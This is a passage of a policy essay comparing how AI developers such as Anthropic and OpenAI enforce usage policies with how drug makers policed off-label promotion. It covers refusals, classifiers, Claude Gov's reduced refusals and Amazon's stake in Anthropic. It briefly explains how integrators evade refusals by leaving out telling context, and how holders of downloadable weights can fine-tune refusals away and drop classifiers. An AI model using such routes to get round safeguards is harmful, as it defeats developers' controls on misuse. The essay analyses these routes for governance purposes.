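Between a drug's seller and the patient there is usually a doctor, who has their own training and duties and can decide not to prescribe. Most uses of an AI model involve no such person. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and each decides what to use it for. Janssen, by contrast, could list every doctor it wanted Immunomedics to visit.

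OpenAI's policy prohibits anyone from offering a tool that gives people tailored advice requiring a licence, as medical or legal advice often does, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. But the company that builds the tool may also choose and pay that professional, who would then be less independent than a patient's own doctor. Involving a professional also doesn't guarantee safe use. Under the fentanyl programme, thousands of patients without opioid tolerance received the drug.

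A violation is easier to prove when no doctor is involved. An off-label prescription is weak evidence of what a sales representative said, but an AI usage policy restricts the use itself. If a police force uses Claude for predictive policing without an exception, Anthropic can suspend the force's access without proving what an integrator's salesperson said.

### What can a model refuse?

During training, developers teach models to refuse certain requests. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If they consistently prefer refusals over bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse requests for those instructions. Developers can also filter the material a model learns from. Klyman reports that OpenAI removed some erotic content from GPT-4's training data and trained the model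 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.

Training builds refusals into the model's weights, so they work wherever the model runs. Claude can refuse a request on Bedrock without help from AWS, but classifiers are separate software. Anthropic applies its real-time classifiers to all traffic for its Covered Models, including on cloud platforms, but whoever runs the platform has to keep them working. The classifiers also have to be able to block a request, which they can't do in the government version of Claude.

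The developer's biggest advantage over a drug company is that its model can refuse requests, which doesn't depend on the partner's willingness to lose a sale. A cloud provider might hesitate to suspend a large customer, but that customer still receives Claude's refusals.

Claude can't reliably enforce many usage rules by refusing requests, because those rules depend on facts outside the prompt. Suppose an integrator's software sends Claude a table of 500 people and asks it to rank them by the likelihood of "event F". Event F could be a missed appointment in a hospital or an arrest in a police system. Claude would receive the same request in both cases, because the integrator chose the column names and wrote the instructions. A partner can avoid refusals by leaving out whatever would trigger them.

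Several rules in OpenAI's policy illustrate the problem:

| Rule | What the model would need to know | Would the prompt reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons development | What the user is designing | Often, if the user describes the weapon |
| No malicious attacks on computer systems | Whether the owner gave permission | Sometimes, but the user can lie |
| No facial recognition databases without consent | Whether the people in the photos agreed | Rarely |
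| No automated high-stakes decisions without human review | What happens to the answer afterwards | Rarely |
| No national security work without approval | Who the customer is and what OpenAI approved | Rarely, though OpenAI's own records may |

Stricter training wouldn't solve this. A model that refused every request to rank people would be useless to the hospital, and developers already test for refusals of harmless prompts. It would be better to make integrators state the client and purpose in the instructions that accompany each request. A dishonest integrator could lie, but if someone stored the prompts, the lie would be written evidence of a deliberate breach.

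### Models that refuse less

A developer can also weaken refusals for a customer it trusts. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that work on classified networks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", but the company didn't say how much less. It said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

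Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean a looser policy. An ordinary model might refuse to summarise a secret document because it treats the document as a leak, but that would be a mistake if the user is an intelligence analyst who is allowed to read it. Anthropic has separately loosened the rules for some agencies, for example to let them identify covert influence campaigns, according to its *Expanding access to Claude for government*.

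The changes to the contract and to the model's refusals need to match. If Anthropic permits a use in the contract but leaves the refusals in place, the agency can't do the work it has paid for. If Anthropic removes refusals more broadly than the contract requires, nothing in the model stops the agency from going beyond the exception. Drug companies don't face this problem because they can add a use to a drug's label without changing the drug.

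Downloadable models lose most of these safeguards. The refusals come with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train the model on examples of answers to prohibited requests until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing power than training the original model. Users can leave out a separate classifier, and the developer sees none of the traffic. A cloud platform can add its own checks to a downloadable model it hosts, but a customer who dislikes them can run the same model elsewhere.

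The developer also can't recall a copy or easily find out how many exist. Klyman cites a study that found more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, under Meta's Llama 2 licence. Meta can't control what happens to these copies, just as a drug company can't control its pills after a sale. But the pills eventually run out, because patients can't copy them the way anyone can copy a model.

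### When the partner is also an investor and supplier

Developers of hosted models can cut customers off, and sometimes do so at considerable cost. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. It was defending its national security record to the Pentagon at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice. Those companies were only customers, and Amazon would probably be harder to cut off because it sells Claude, owns part of Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

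Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $190.4 billion in June 2026 (Bishop, *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, 2026). It could invest another $15 billion under an existing agreement, and after Anthropic's planned stock market listing it would own 14.7% of the company, generally without voting rights (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Amazon therefore couldn't use its shares to vote down strict enforcement, but it could still put pressure on Anthropic as a supplier and seller.

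Anthropic trains and runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's spending commitments to all cloud providers at no less than $475 billion, about 23% of it to AWS. Anthropic owes much of the total regardless of how much its customers use Claude. If it withdrew Claude from Bedrock in a dispute over enforcement, it would lose its sales there and would probably still have to pay AWS for computing.

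Amazon is less dependent on Claude. It has also invested $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal with a similar commitment to buy cloud services, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in October that within two to three years, six to eight models could handle at least 95% of the work customers need (Millward, 2026, in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If he is right, most Bedrock customers could replace Claude without leaving Amazon.

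Janssen was in a much stronger position with Immunomedics than Anthropic is with Amazon, because Janssen could have ended the promotion agreement and continued selling Balversa itself. Anthropic has spread its spending among several suppliers to reduce its dependence on Amazon. Bishop reported that more of this spending will go to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon. But Google also sells Claude and owns part of Anthropic, so using more of its chips shifts some of Anthropic's dependence from one distribution partner to another.

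Amazon's stake in Anthropic is large enough to give it a reason to prevent serious misuse. A 1% fall in the stake's value would cost Amazon about $1.9 billion on paper, more than five times what Anthropic paid Amazon and Google together for distribution in 2025. But that risk may not influence AWS staff whose pay depends on cloud sales.

While Anthropic is short of computing power, suspending one customer may cost it little, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else or cut back its expensive short-term contracts. If demand slowed, Anthropic could have to pay for computing power that nobody used, and suspending a customer would cost it more. Anthropic may therefore face the most pressure not to enforce its policies after sales stop growing.

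### Is the drug record too different to be useful?

One could argue that the drug cases reveal little about AI because sales representatives caused those violations, whereas AI customers cause their own. Drug representatives persuaded doctors to prescribe, often by misleading them, but a customer who uses Claude for prohibited surveillance usually already wants to do it. Approved brochures, training and accompanied visits wouldn't stop that customer, and there is no deceived buyer who might later complain.

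American drug enforcement also relied on criminal law, claims over public money and rewards for whistleblowers, tools that often don't apply to a breach of a usage policy. The drug record consists mainly of exposed cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI partners will break the rules.

A partner's incentive to break the policy doesn't depend on what it sells or whose idea the violation was. If an integrator could win a police contract by ignoring Anthropic's policy, and expects the penalty to cost less than the contract is worth, it has the same reason to go ahead as a company promoting a drug off-label. Drug companies acted on that incentive even though they risked prosecution and settlements of hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI partner that risks only losing access to one of several models has less to deter it.

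This is a good argument about motive, but it doesn't establish how often violations will happen, because drug companies had nothing like a model's ability to refuse a request. The drug record is most relevant to integrators and resellers that market a model for a particular purpose. For a cloud platform whose customers choose their own uses, the record is more helpful on detection, especially on how little a seller may find when it checks its own sales.
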